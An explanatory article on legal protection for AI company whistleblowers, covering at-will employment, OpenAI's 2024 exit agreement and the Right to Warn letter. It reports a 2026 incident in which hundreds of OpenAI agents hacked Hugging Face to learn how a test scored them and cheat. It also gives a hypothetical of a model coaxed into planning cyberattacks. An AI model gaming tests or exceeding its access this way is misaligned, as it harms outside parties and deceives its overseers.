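# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees and enforceable promises not to retaliate

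## Terms of employment, equity and whistleblowing law

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses information about wrongdoing or danger at an organisation. Some employers retaliate, which means they harm the worker because of the disclosure, for example by dismissing them or shutting them out of a sale of company shares. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation only in some circumstances. This limit is a particular problem for people who work at companies developing artificial intelligence (AI), because they may learn of a danger that no law yet requires the company to avoid.

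Suppose a researcher at an AI company runs a routine safety test on a new model. The model normally refuses dangerous requests, but with some coaxing it will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that the researcher thinks anyone could bypass, then releases the model. This example is slightly altered from one in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. In the original, the company also publicly misstates its test results, and Bullock and Arnold still think it highly uncertain whether it has done anything illegal. Without the misstatement, a prosecutor would have an even weaker case. Their employee reports confidentially to a government agency, while the researcher here is considering telling the public and wants to know what the company could do in response.

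### Employment at will

In the United States, the company could fire the researcher. American courts presume that employment is "at will", meaning that either side can end it at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. The presumption holds in every state except Montana, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, and it also lets an employer cut pay or benefits without notice. Most other countries allow dismissal only for cause, such as misconduct, poor performance or economic necessity. California, home to most of the companies that train the most capable models, has written the rule into statute. The California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) lets either party end a job of no fixed term by giving notice.

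So a dismissed worker has to show that the employer acted for a reason the law forbids, not just that the dismissal was unfair or foolish. The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* says the forbidden reasons include discrimination, a worker's refusal to do something illegal, and retaliation for reporting "illegal or unsafe workplace practices". An AI model that endangers people outside the company does not clearly count as an unsafe workplace practice.

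Judges have also made exceptions. Under the most widely recognised one, an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that offends public policy, such as the employee having reported a crime. NCSL notes that most states that accept this exception look only to policy in their constitutions and statutes. A researcher in those states must therefore again look for a law that the company has broken. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the same think tank as Bullock and Arnold, gives a somewhat more hopeful account, in which whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety. But even a lawyer has trouble predicting how a particular court will decide, and a researcher needs that prediction before choosing whether to speak.

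At-will employment is only a default, and a contract can override it. Union agreements usually require cause for dismissal. Individual employees rarely get such terms unless they are senior, but the at-will rule allows a company to promise all its staff that it will not fire them for particular reasons.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

Contracts can also work against the researcher, who will probably have signed a confidentiality agreement on joining and may face a non-disparagement clause on leaving. A confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA) forbids revealing non-public information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, whether or not the facts behind it are secret. The U.S. *Speak Out Act*, which concerns only disputes over sexual harassment and assault, makes much the same distinction. It defines a nondisclosure clause as a promise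 not to disclose or discuss certain conduct or information, and a nondisparagement clause as a promise not to make a negative statement about another party.

A non-disparagement clause differs from a confidentiality agreement because it restricts criticism even when the criticism reveals no secrets. If a former employee tells a reporter, "The company finished training its next model in March, and it is the best we ever built," and the company has not announced the model, the statement breaches a confidentiality agreement but disparages nobody. The employee would breach a non-disparagement clause, without revealing any secret, by saying, "Anyone who reads the company's published safety reports can see that it releases models recklessly."

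The researcher's warning would probably breach both a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause, since it combines an internal test result with an accusation. Leaving out the test result would ease the confidentiality problem, but it would also remove most of the reason to believe the warning, and the non-disparagement clause would still cover the accusation. OpenAI's (2024) exit contract contained both kinds of clause.

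A trade secret is information that a company takes reasonable care to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. Both state and federal law penalise people who wrongfully reveal one, so an employee would not be free to publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) even without an NDA.

### Equity and tender offers

The researcher may have more at stake than a salary. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar units of ownership. Employees earn this equity in stages by staying at the company, a process called vesting. If a grant of 4,800 units vests in equal monthly parts over four years, someone who leaves after 30 months ordinarily keeps the 3,000 vested units and loses the 1,800 unvested ones. However, a contract can attach conditions even to vested equity.

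Restricted stock units are promises to hand over shares later. Most US private companies that grant them require both a period of service and a "liquidity event", such as a stock-market listing or a sale of the company, according to *Tax and Legal Considerations for Global Tender Offers* (2025) by the law firm Baker McKenzie. An employee can therefore complete the required service and still hold no shares. To let that person sell early, the company typically has to waive the liquidity condition.

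Even fully vested equity can be hard to turn into cash. Holders of listed shares have this ability, called liquidity, on any trading day, but holders of private-company shares mostly do not. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, explain that investors may not trade private-company securities freely, and that shares from certain employee plans count as "restricted", so holders need a legal exemption to resell them. A company's own agreements often add obstacles. Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a 2026 law firm guide, mentions transfer restrictions and rights of first refusal, which typically let the company or an existing investor buy the shares on the terms an outside buyer has offered.

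Employees of large private companies therefore tend to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or an outside investor offers to buy equity from many holders. The SEC's *Tender offer* describes these offers as open for a limited time at a fixed price. When the company is publicly traded, federal rules generally require the buyer to open the offer to every holder of the class of shares and to pay them all the highest price paid to any holder.

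Gunderson Dettmer's *Tender Offers* (2023), another law firm's guide, notes that private companies are mostly exempt from the requirement to include everyone. The news site Technical.ly goes further, saying that the company has full discretion over who may take part, although it must treat all participants alike. Carlton Fields describes two federal rules that still apply, neither of which governs whom the company invites: a ban on misleading statements and a minimum offer period of 20 business days, which SEC staff shortened to 10 for certain cash offers in April 2026.

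In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, roughly a third of the total. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, and for many the sale was their first chance to cash out since the launch of ChatGPT. A further sale of about $7 billion followed in 2026, again open to former staff, according to Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*. The general rules on tender offers did not entitle former employees to take part in either sale.

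In 2024, Jacob Hilton called on AI companies to make a binding promise not to retaliate and to guarantee equal access to such sales. He is a mathematician who used to work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, according to his MATS profile, *Jacob Hilton*. He is now vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of how neural networks compute. ARC lists Paul Christiano as executive director, Hilton's former post.

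### Four recipients of a concern

Whether the law protects the researcher depends heavily on who hears the concern. Protection is usually broadest for concerns raised with a manager or the board, and narrows for those taken to a regulator or legislator, then to an outside evaluator, and then to the press or the public.

The narrowing reflects the risks of disclosure as well as deference to employers. A manager is already entitled to know the company's secrets. An official has no such entitlement but can keep them confidential and may have the power to act. Publishing them in a newspaper reveals them to everyone, including competitors and people who want to misuse the model. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could acquire a rival's research by hiring the right person, and a published account of a dangerous capability might help someone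 reproduce it.

American statutes largely follow this logic. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers reports within the company and to government. According to a summary by the Harvard law student Ben Gantt, the state's newer Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects some employees of the most advanced developers who report to federal officials, the state attorney general or certain colleagues. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in 2025, would protect employees who warn appropriate officials or people inside the company of danger. Bullock and Arnold conclude that it would probably not cover disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. Trade-secret law is similar. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official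 or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

LawAI notes that some federal statutes protect only reports to the proper authorities. Under such a statute, a worker who tells a manager first may have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

Outside evaluators test AI models or examine a developer's safety practices without being part of the company or the state. One of them is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI later let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the episode, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Evaluators like these may understand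 a worrying test result better than most officials would. But an employee who tells them more than the company agreed to share may be in much the same legal position as one who has called a journalist, if the relevant statute protects only reports to the employer or the government.

### Three questions for any whistleblower law

Legislators writing a whistleblower law must decide what a worker may report, to whom, and what remedy the worker has if the employer retaliates. As Gantt stresses, they must also decide which workers the law covers, since a law that covers employees may leave out contractors. A disclosure that meets the law's conditions is called a protected disclosure.

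Whistleblower laws differ mainly in whether they protect reports of dangers as well as reports of lawbreaking. California's section 1102.5 protects only reports of legal violations. Illinois also protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Under such wording, a researcher would not need to identify a broken law, or even turn out to be right, as long as the belief was honest. The word "specific" still excludes many concerns. Bullock and Arnold think similar language in the federal bill would probably exclude highly speculative future harms, and some of the gravest worries about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet. A test result showing that a finished model can carry out a cyberattack would qualify much more easily.

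Protection under section 1102.5 depends on who receives a disclosure as well as what it reveals. An employee who sends evidence of a crime only to a newspaper has not made a protected disclosure under that section.

A worker who has suffered retaliation can typically sue the employer or complain to a government agency, and may win money or the old job back. Reinstatement and lost wages are fairly simple remedies for a court to work out. The loss from a missed tender offer is probably harder to calculate, because it depends on how much the company would have let that person sell and on what the shares do afterwards. A few statutes also provide payments to whistleblowers for useful information, whether or not anyone has retaliated. The SEC's programme awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each.

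If the researcher goes to the press, section 1102.5 does not apply, because the report describes no violation and a newspaper is neither the employer nor the government. The question of remedy therefore does not arise. The federal bill might well cover the danger itself, but the claim would still fail because the researcher went to the press. If the researcher gave the same warning in confidence to the right official, the bill could protect the disclosure, but section 1102.5 still would not.

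## The OpenAI exit agreement and how such clauses silence people

If the researcher resigned before speaking out, the company could no longer fire them, but it might still control their equity. Until May 2024, OpenAI sent departing staff a contract called a General Release and told them they would keep their vested equity only if they signed. Those who signed the contract promised never to reveal its terms or criticise the company. Outsiders could read it only after someone leaked it to the news site Vox, which published several versions.

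### The terms of the General Release

The contract came with a covering letter. In the 2024 version, OpenAI confirmed the employee's resignation and said that their units in Aestas Management Company, a holding company for staff equity, would stop vesting on their last day. To keep any units that had already vested, the employee had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, and the letter did not mention that this one also restricted what the employee could say.

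A contract normally needs consideration, meaning each side gives the other something of value. Companies that want promises from departing staff usually offer severance money they do not already owe. Paragraph 1 of the General Release lists only one benefit for the employee, keeping the units that had vested by the last day. In effect, OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. The company could have answered that the units had never been unconditional, because the covering letter said the requirement to sign a release came from section 4 of the agreements that granted them. But agreeing in advance to sign some release is very different from agreeing to the terms of this one.

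Under paragraphs 5 to 7, the employee gave up nearly every legal claim over OpenAI's past conduct, including whistleblowing and retaliation claims and claims the employee did not yet know about. The employee could still give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations, but waived any money an agency might recover on their behalf.

Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms and the settlement amount secret forever. The employee could share them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but was liable if any of those people passed them on. There were exceptions for legal duties, for rights that nobody can sign away and for information about sexual harassment or abuse. As worded, the paragraph did not cover the fact of having signed an agreement. But the ban on criticism was one of the terms, so a former employee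 who said "I'm not allowed to criticise OpenAI" would have broken the contract.

Paragraph 11 set the penalties. Someone who broke the promises of secrecy or non-disparagement owed OpenAI "all damages" it might incur, with no upper limit. OpenAI could also take back whatever it had given under the agreement, expressly including equity, and recover its legal fees if it won. It could therefore still try to take back a signer's equity years later over a critical blog post.

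Paragraph 12 repeated the duty of confidentiality that employees accept when they join, and defined the protected information very broadly. The examples included the company's policies, staffing and even "philosophies".

In paragraph 14, the employee made two promises. The first was not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, prospective staff, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. The second was not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and equity holders, so criticism of the chief executive or a large investor could break it too. The paragraph made exceptions for court orders, legal duties and rights that employees cannot waive, such as the right to act together with colleagues over working conditions.

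Of the four kinds of recipient described earlier, the company itself and government agencies were fairly safe choices for someone who had signed the agreement. A member of Congress does not obviously count as an "agency", and newspapers and outside evaluators such as METR certainly do not.

Paragraph 20 sent disputes to a private arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a judge or jury, although either side could still ask a court for an injunction. The two sides would split the cost of the arbitration, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. Arbitrators' decisions generally set no precedent, so a former employee who challenged the clause and won might not have settled its meaning for anyone else.

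### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's withdrawal

Vox reported that most people who received the contract gave in and signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, did not sign. He left in April 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans.

On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c proposed raising money to repay Kokotajlo part of what his refusal had cost him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, but gave no dollar figure. He wrote that he had wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say, and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he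 joined. Another user thought donors' money would be better spent on a lawsuit than on compensation, because a ruling that OpenAI could not take vested equity would help every former employee.

Few people outside these circles noticed until mid-May, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, both resigned. Leike's announcement said only "I resigned." On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, offered an explanation for why former staff said so little. She had seen the exit agreement and reported the lifetime ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity. She wrote that confidentiality agreements were common in Silicon Valley, but putting equity people had already earned at risk was not.

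Leike did criticise the company in public that same morning, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to *OpenAI*, Zvi's blog post about the departures. His example is hard to interpret, because outsiders did not know whether he had signed anything.

After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources considered this a change of policy, but when she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." A day after the article appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on social media. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, which he said he had not known about. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision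 dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper's second article, on 22 May, made the apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed the covering letter with the 60-day condition. The documents that set up the equity holding company, dated 10 April 2023, let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". They also let it decide who could join tender offers. All three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. This does not prove that Altman knew about the terms, because chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. It is harder for Kwon to say he did not know, because the letter is short and states the condition in plain language.

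The second article also described how the company pressured people to sign. In two cases, the offer of the release expired after seven days, although the letter gave people 60 days to sign one. When one employee asked for another week to consult a lawyer, the company replied by email that it required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative wrote back that not signing "could impact your equity". Paragraph 9 of the contract had employees declare that they were signing without duress, and that they had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. When one man hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he could not sell it in future tender offers.

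Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back equity may well have been true, because the company never has to carry out its threat to take equity back if nearly everyone signs the agreement.

On the day of the second article, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork, release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and never take vested equity, even from people who had not signed. Under those terms, Kokotajlo should have kept his units. The duty of confidentiality still applied to everyone.

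A mutual provision also forbids the company to disparage the former employee. Piper later wrote that this exception covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. If so, some of the people best placed to judge OpenAI's conduct now run its main competitor and may still not be free to criticise OpenAI.

### How many people it covered, and what it forbade

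Around the end of May 2024, the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compiled an incomplete list of former staff to work out who might be under a non-disparagement agreement. It concluded that more than 500 people might have signed one, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. The list included people in senior roles at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. The post argued that nobody can credibly evaluate or regulate AI companies while legally bound not to criticise one of them.

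The 500 figure is an upper estimate of how many people OpenAI asked to sign, not of how many signed. The writers removed at least three people from their roster of policy and safety staff after those people reported that they had never signed. The figure of five releases is even less informative. Piper replied under the post that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the change had all since told her they had been released, as had many others. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not been released. Those who had signed earlier did not always get an email, but could get a release by asking. Her sources were not a random sample, but they did not come from any particular group that OpenAI might have favoured. Most people probably did get their release and saw no reason to announce it.

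The writers also read paragraph 14 very broadly. They took its promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships to bar former employees from "any actions which might make the company less valuable". One of them explained that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts or damages a business, and that the paragraph's list of relationships, from suppliers to investors, seemed to cover almost everything. On that reading, a former employee who helped draft a strict AI regulation could owe OpenAI damages.

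Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of these agreements and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, thought this was a wild misinterpretation. He thought the promise only barred people from stealing the company's business relationships, for instance by luring away its staff. The writers added his view to the post in a note, where they said that, as non-lawyers, they were not confident he was wrong.

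The wording mostly supports Hilton's reading. The list of relationships omits customers and regulators, which a ban on anything that harms the business would probably include. Paragraph 11 also mentions "non-solicitation" obligations elsewhere in the agreement, and it probably means this promise, since nothing before the promise resembles one. OpenAI's release emails also used the term "non-solicitation". Still, if a public warning led an engineer to turn down a job at OpenAI or an investor to pull out, a lawyer for the company could plausibly call that interference.

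The promise not to disparage is the more serious restriction, however the agreement is read. The text makes no exception for true statements, though some people who signed assumed that it could not cover fair and accurate criticism. It lists "disparaging" and "derogatory" statements alongside "defamatory" and "libelous" ones. Defamation already requires a false statement, so "disparaging" and "derogatory" would add little unless they covered true statements too. The best defence would be that a sober safety warning is not "calculated" to harm anyone's reputation. Another commenter gave the example of a researcher whose safety tests rank OpenAI below its competitors. That researcher might have a good defence but would not want to have to test it.

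Hilton also doubted that the clause had much effect on people in policy and evaluation jobs. They tend to avoid criticising individual companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan, and some of the jobs require them to give up their equity. He agreed that it was "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have used the agreements so widely, and that the harm was greater when the person who had signed was more prominent.

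The two sides disagreed about what would count as evidence. A commenter suggested that, before accusing anyone of a breach of trust, critics should find a case in which an official knew something damaging about OpenAI but said something bland because of this clause rather than ordinary confidentiality. One of the post's writers replied that outsiders can't tell a gagged official from a contented one. That seems right, and it is a good reason for officials to disclose such agreements when they take the job, though it isn't evidence that any particular official held back.

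### How a clause works without enforcement

Paragraph 14 could have discouraged people from speaking even though OpenAI might never have won a case under it, and suing a former employee over a reasonable safety concern would have been terrible publicity. Suppose someone holds $2 million of vested units and thinks there is a 2% chance that OpenAI would sue and win. Their expected loss from publishing a critical article is $40,000, before any legal fees, and they gain nothing financially. Even a small risk can make silence the sensible choice for them, although the public might benefit greatly from the article.

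Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now leads research at METR, described a different experience in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She had signed the agreement, but at the time she thought it absurd that OpenAI might sue someone over a true and reasonable statement, and lawyers later advised her that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty never affected what she did. She had sold all her equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and it had not occurred to her that the company could take it back. If the contract influenced her, she thought, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

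Yet Barnes wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their honest criticisms of AI companies with more than a few trusted people. She named three larger causes. The first was confidentiality agreements, which already ruled out criticism based on anything seen inside the company, so the exit agreement's ban mattered only for criticism based on other information. The second was companies' informal power. A company can become less keen to collaborate, apply its confidentiality rules more strictly, make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, or lie to staff about the critic's behaviour. The third was that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

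This is one person's recollection, but Barnes had little to gain from sharing it. METR depends on the cooperation of AI companies, so she was describing pressures that her own organisation faces. If she is right, OpenAI removed the most shocking restraint on its former staff in May 2024 and left the stronger ones in place. Barnes wanted companies to protect employees who report safety concerns, even when this means revealing confidential information. She also liked Paul Christiano's proposal that a company mark certain public commitments, such as a promise to pause development at some level of risk, and let employees attach anonymous public caveats or contradictions.

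Kokotajlo's experience fits her account. He had refused the exit agreement so that he could criticise OpenAI, and in June 2024 he helped organise a group of whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that his only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the charges seemed thin because agreements signed by staff forbade them to say more. There may have been little more to tell, but nobody outside the company could check. The confidentiality agreement was enough to prevent that, even without the General Release.

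The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, has gathered evidence from other industries. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), it interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise on handling their reports. GAO chose them for their relevant experience, not at random. In the report, "NDA" covers both non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements, and a view is attributed to "most" specialists if at least four of the six organisations expressed it.

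Most of the specialists told GAO that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs can discourage people from reporting wrongdoing, even when a court would not enforce the agreement, because employees may not know that. Some said the fear of an expensive legal fight also deters people, and two mentioned the cost of paying a lawyer just to find out what an NDA allows. One said potential whistleblowers worry more about being blacklisted across their profession than about trouble at their current workplace. Barnes's informal pressures are similar, and they may be harder to escape in an industry with only a few leading companies.

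An employee could read every word of the General Release and still not understand their rights. GAO describes a California law, in force since 2022, that requires an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause to state that the employee may still disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. Paragraph 14 contains no such statement. It preserves "protected rights" only to the extent that employees cannot waive them by agreement. A lawyer might be able to say which rights those are, but an employee with seven days to sign may not have time to find a lawyer.

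GAO did not survey workers or estimate how many reports NDAs had prevented. None of its interviewees came from an AI company, and several of the organisations it interviewed exist to support whistleblowers and might be expected to take their side. The most useful evidence came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its officials said that some people had refused to talk to investigators, or had told them less, because of an NDA. Others had cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers. The FTC regards contract terms that impede its investigations as unenforceable, so some people kept quiet because of promises that the agency considered void. GAO does not report how often this happened.

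OpenAI's secrecy clause made such effects hard to detect. Readers can discount the silence of former staff if they know the company forbids criticism, but if the ban is secret, they may conclude that the former staff have no complaints. The "canaries" in the post's title were an attempt to solve this problem. Some internet companies used to publish a statement that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data, which they could take down if one arrived. The post instead asked former OpenAI employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous.

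OpenAI released one early employee from its ban on criticism but not from his promise of secrecy, so he felt unable to announce that he was free to criticize it. He wrote to the company for permission, and it agreed. Others in his position may have stayed quiet.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements, though it put much less pressure on people to sign them. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the company had asked at least one employee to promise, for a significant financial reward, never to criticise it or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had decided that this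 conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also said he regretted that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that the ones he had seen clearly forbade it. Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months there, confirmed this in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, writing that he had agreed to keep the "terms and existence" of his own agreement confidential. OpenAI's paragraph 10 covered only the terms. McCandlish later clarified that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements.

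In most other respects Nanda's contract was far milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave him a cash payment for signing and paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him. He had no equity at stake. The promise not to disparage applied to both sides, and it had express exceptions for disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law and for reports of crimes or regulatory breaches. Nanda could have refused and lost only the payment. He signed anyway, and wrote afterwards that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing.

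Anthropic released him from both promises when he asked. If he hadn't asked, his position would have been uncertain, because McCandlish had said the company would keep honouring its obligations under mutual agreements, and his was mutual. He then described himself as broadly a fan of Anthropic. His main criticism was that it might be too willing to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between developers.

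Less is public about the rest of the industry. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, who had left OpenAI before any of his equity vested, reported that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. He did have a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company, which he called far more normal. Such a clause may temporarily stop someone from recruiting former colleagues, but it does not stop them from criticising the company.

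## The argument that AI developers owe protection to staff who speak out

OpenAI dropped its exit agreement after a journalist exposed it. No court or regulator had told it to, and it could have kept the agreement if it had been willing to live with the publicity. Some former employees thought AI companies should not have that choice. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who work at AI companies know things about the risks that outsiders cannot find out.
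2. Many of the most serious risks are not yet illegal, so ordinary whistleblower law does not protect people who report them.
3. The person who gives a warning bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to the public.
4. Companies have a motive to suppress warnings and the means to do it.
5. AI developers therefore owe these people protection, and it must not depend on the companies' goodwill.

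The fullest statement of the argument is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published on 4 June 2024. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, formerly of Anthropic, still worked at Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

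The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns. Nor will it retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
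3. The company will support a culture of open criticism. It will allow current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an independent organisation, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. Once other processes have failed, a current or former employee may make confidential information about risks public, and the company will not retaliate. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

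According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to a new Safety and Security Committee and an "Integrity Line" that staff could use anonymously at any hour, but neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. A company hotline meets only part of the signatories' request, which also included a route to regulators and outside experts, and anonymity that employees could verify. Google did not respond to the press.

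### What insiders know and may reveal

Ziegler replied to OpenAI that outsiders find it very hard to tell how seriously a company takes its safety commitments. The hacking of Hugging Face in 2026 supports his point. METR and Redwood Research, who investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them so they could cheat, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hugging Face could perhaps have worked out that someone had broken in, but not what the agents had been telling each other. But the public learned all this without a whistleblower, because OpenAI disclosed the incident and let investigators in.

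Outsiders also uncover plenty of corporate wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had the best access to the facts, but journalists and industry regulators also exposed many of the frauds, and no single group accounted for more than a fifth of the cases. But fraud tends to leave traces in published accounts, while a dangerous ability in a model that the company uses only internally may leave no trace outside until something goes wrong. So the claim that insiders know what outsiders cannot is strongest for unreleased models and decisions about safeguards, and weaker for a model that anyone can download or pay to test.

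If insiders' knowledge is valuable because it is secret, protecting people who reveal it could help competitors and attackers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article broadly in favour of whistleblowing, grants that executives are right to fear staff giving away trade secrets in its name. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders answers this concern by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. He defines a trade secret as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them, and confidential information as anything non-public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. Most warnings need only this broader kind of information, such as the fact that managers ignored a failed safety test, which would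 not help a rival build a better model.

This answers the worry about competitors better than the worry about attackers. A set of prompts that gets a model to plan a cyberattack may be worthless to a rival, and so not a trade secret in Saunders's sense, but publishing it could get people hurt. The four principles have no exception for dangerous information, only the general promise to avoid unnecessary disclosure. A company adopting them should add such an exception, and the signatories would probably have little reason to object.

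### Dangers that break no law

The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity. This was mostly right about American law in 2024, although California has since closed part of the gap. For example, several developers have published a "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary commitment to have certain safeguards in place before their models reach certain levels of capability. AIWI argued in *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 post published before the California law, that an employee who reported a breach of such a policy would have no protection unless the company had given staff a right they could enforce in court.

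Whistleblower law's requirement that the reported conduct be illegal is useful because a court can check whether someone broke a rule. Without that requirement, a company may have to protect people who have only their own judgment that something is dangerous. They could be mistaken or using safety concerns to pursue a grievance.

The best evidence on frivolous accusations comes from the False Claims Act, whose rewards should attract them if anything does. This American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. A working paper version of *Who Blows the Whistle* compares health care, where suits under the act are common because the government pays many of the bills, with other industries. Employees brought 41% of the frauds to light in health care and 14% elsewhere, yet the share of frivolous suits was lower in health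 care. The paper counts suits as frivolous if courts dismissed them or they settled for less than $3 million.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a much larger sample of more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. It examined what happened when appeals court decisions raised the rewards in some parts of the country but not others. The courts affected received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, and slightly larger shares won the government's backing or ended in a settlement. If the extra suits had been mostly junk, the department would presumably have rejected them quickly.

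These results are reassuring about confidential reports to officials, but less so about warnings to the public. Under the False Claims Act, the government investigates in secret before it decides whether to join a case, while nobody checks a social media post before it goes out. Fraud is also easier to establish than whether a model is too dangerous to release, since informed people can disagree about that even after seeing all the evidence.

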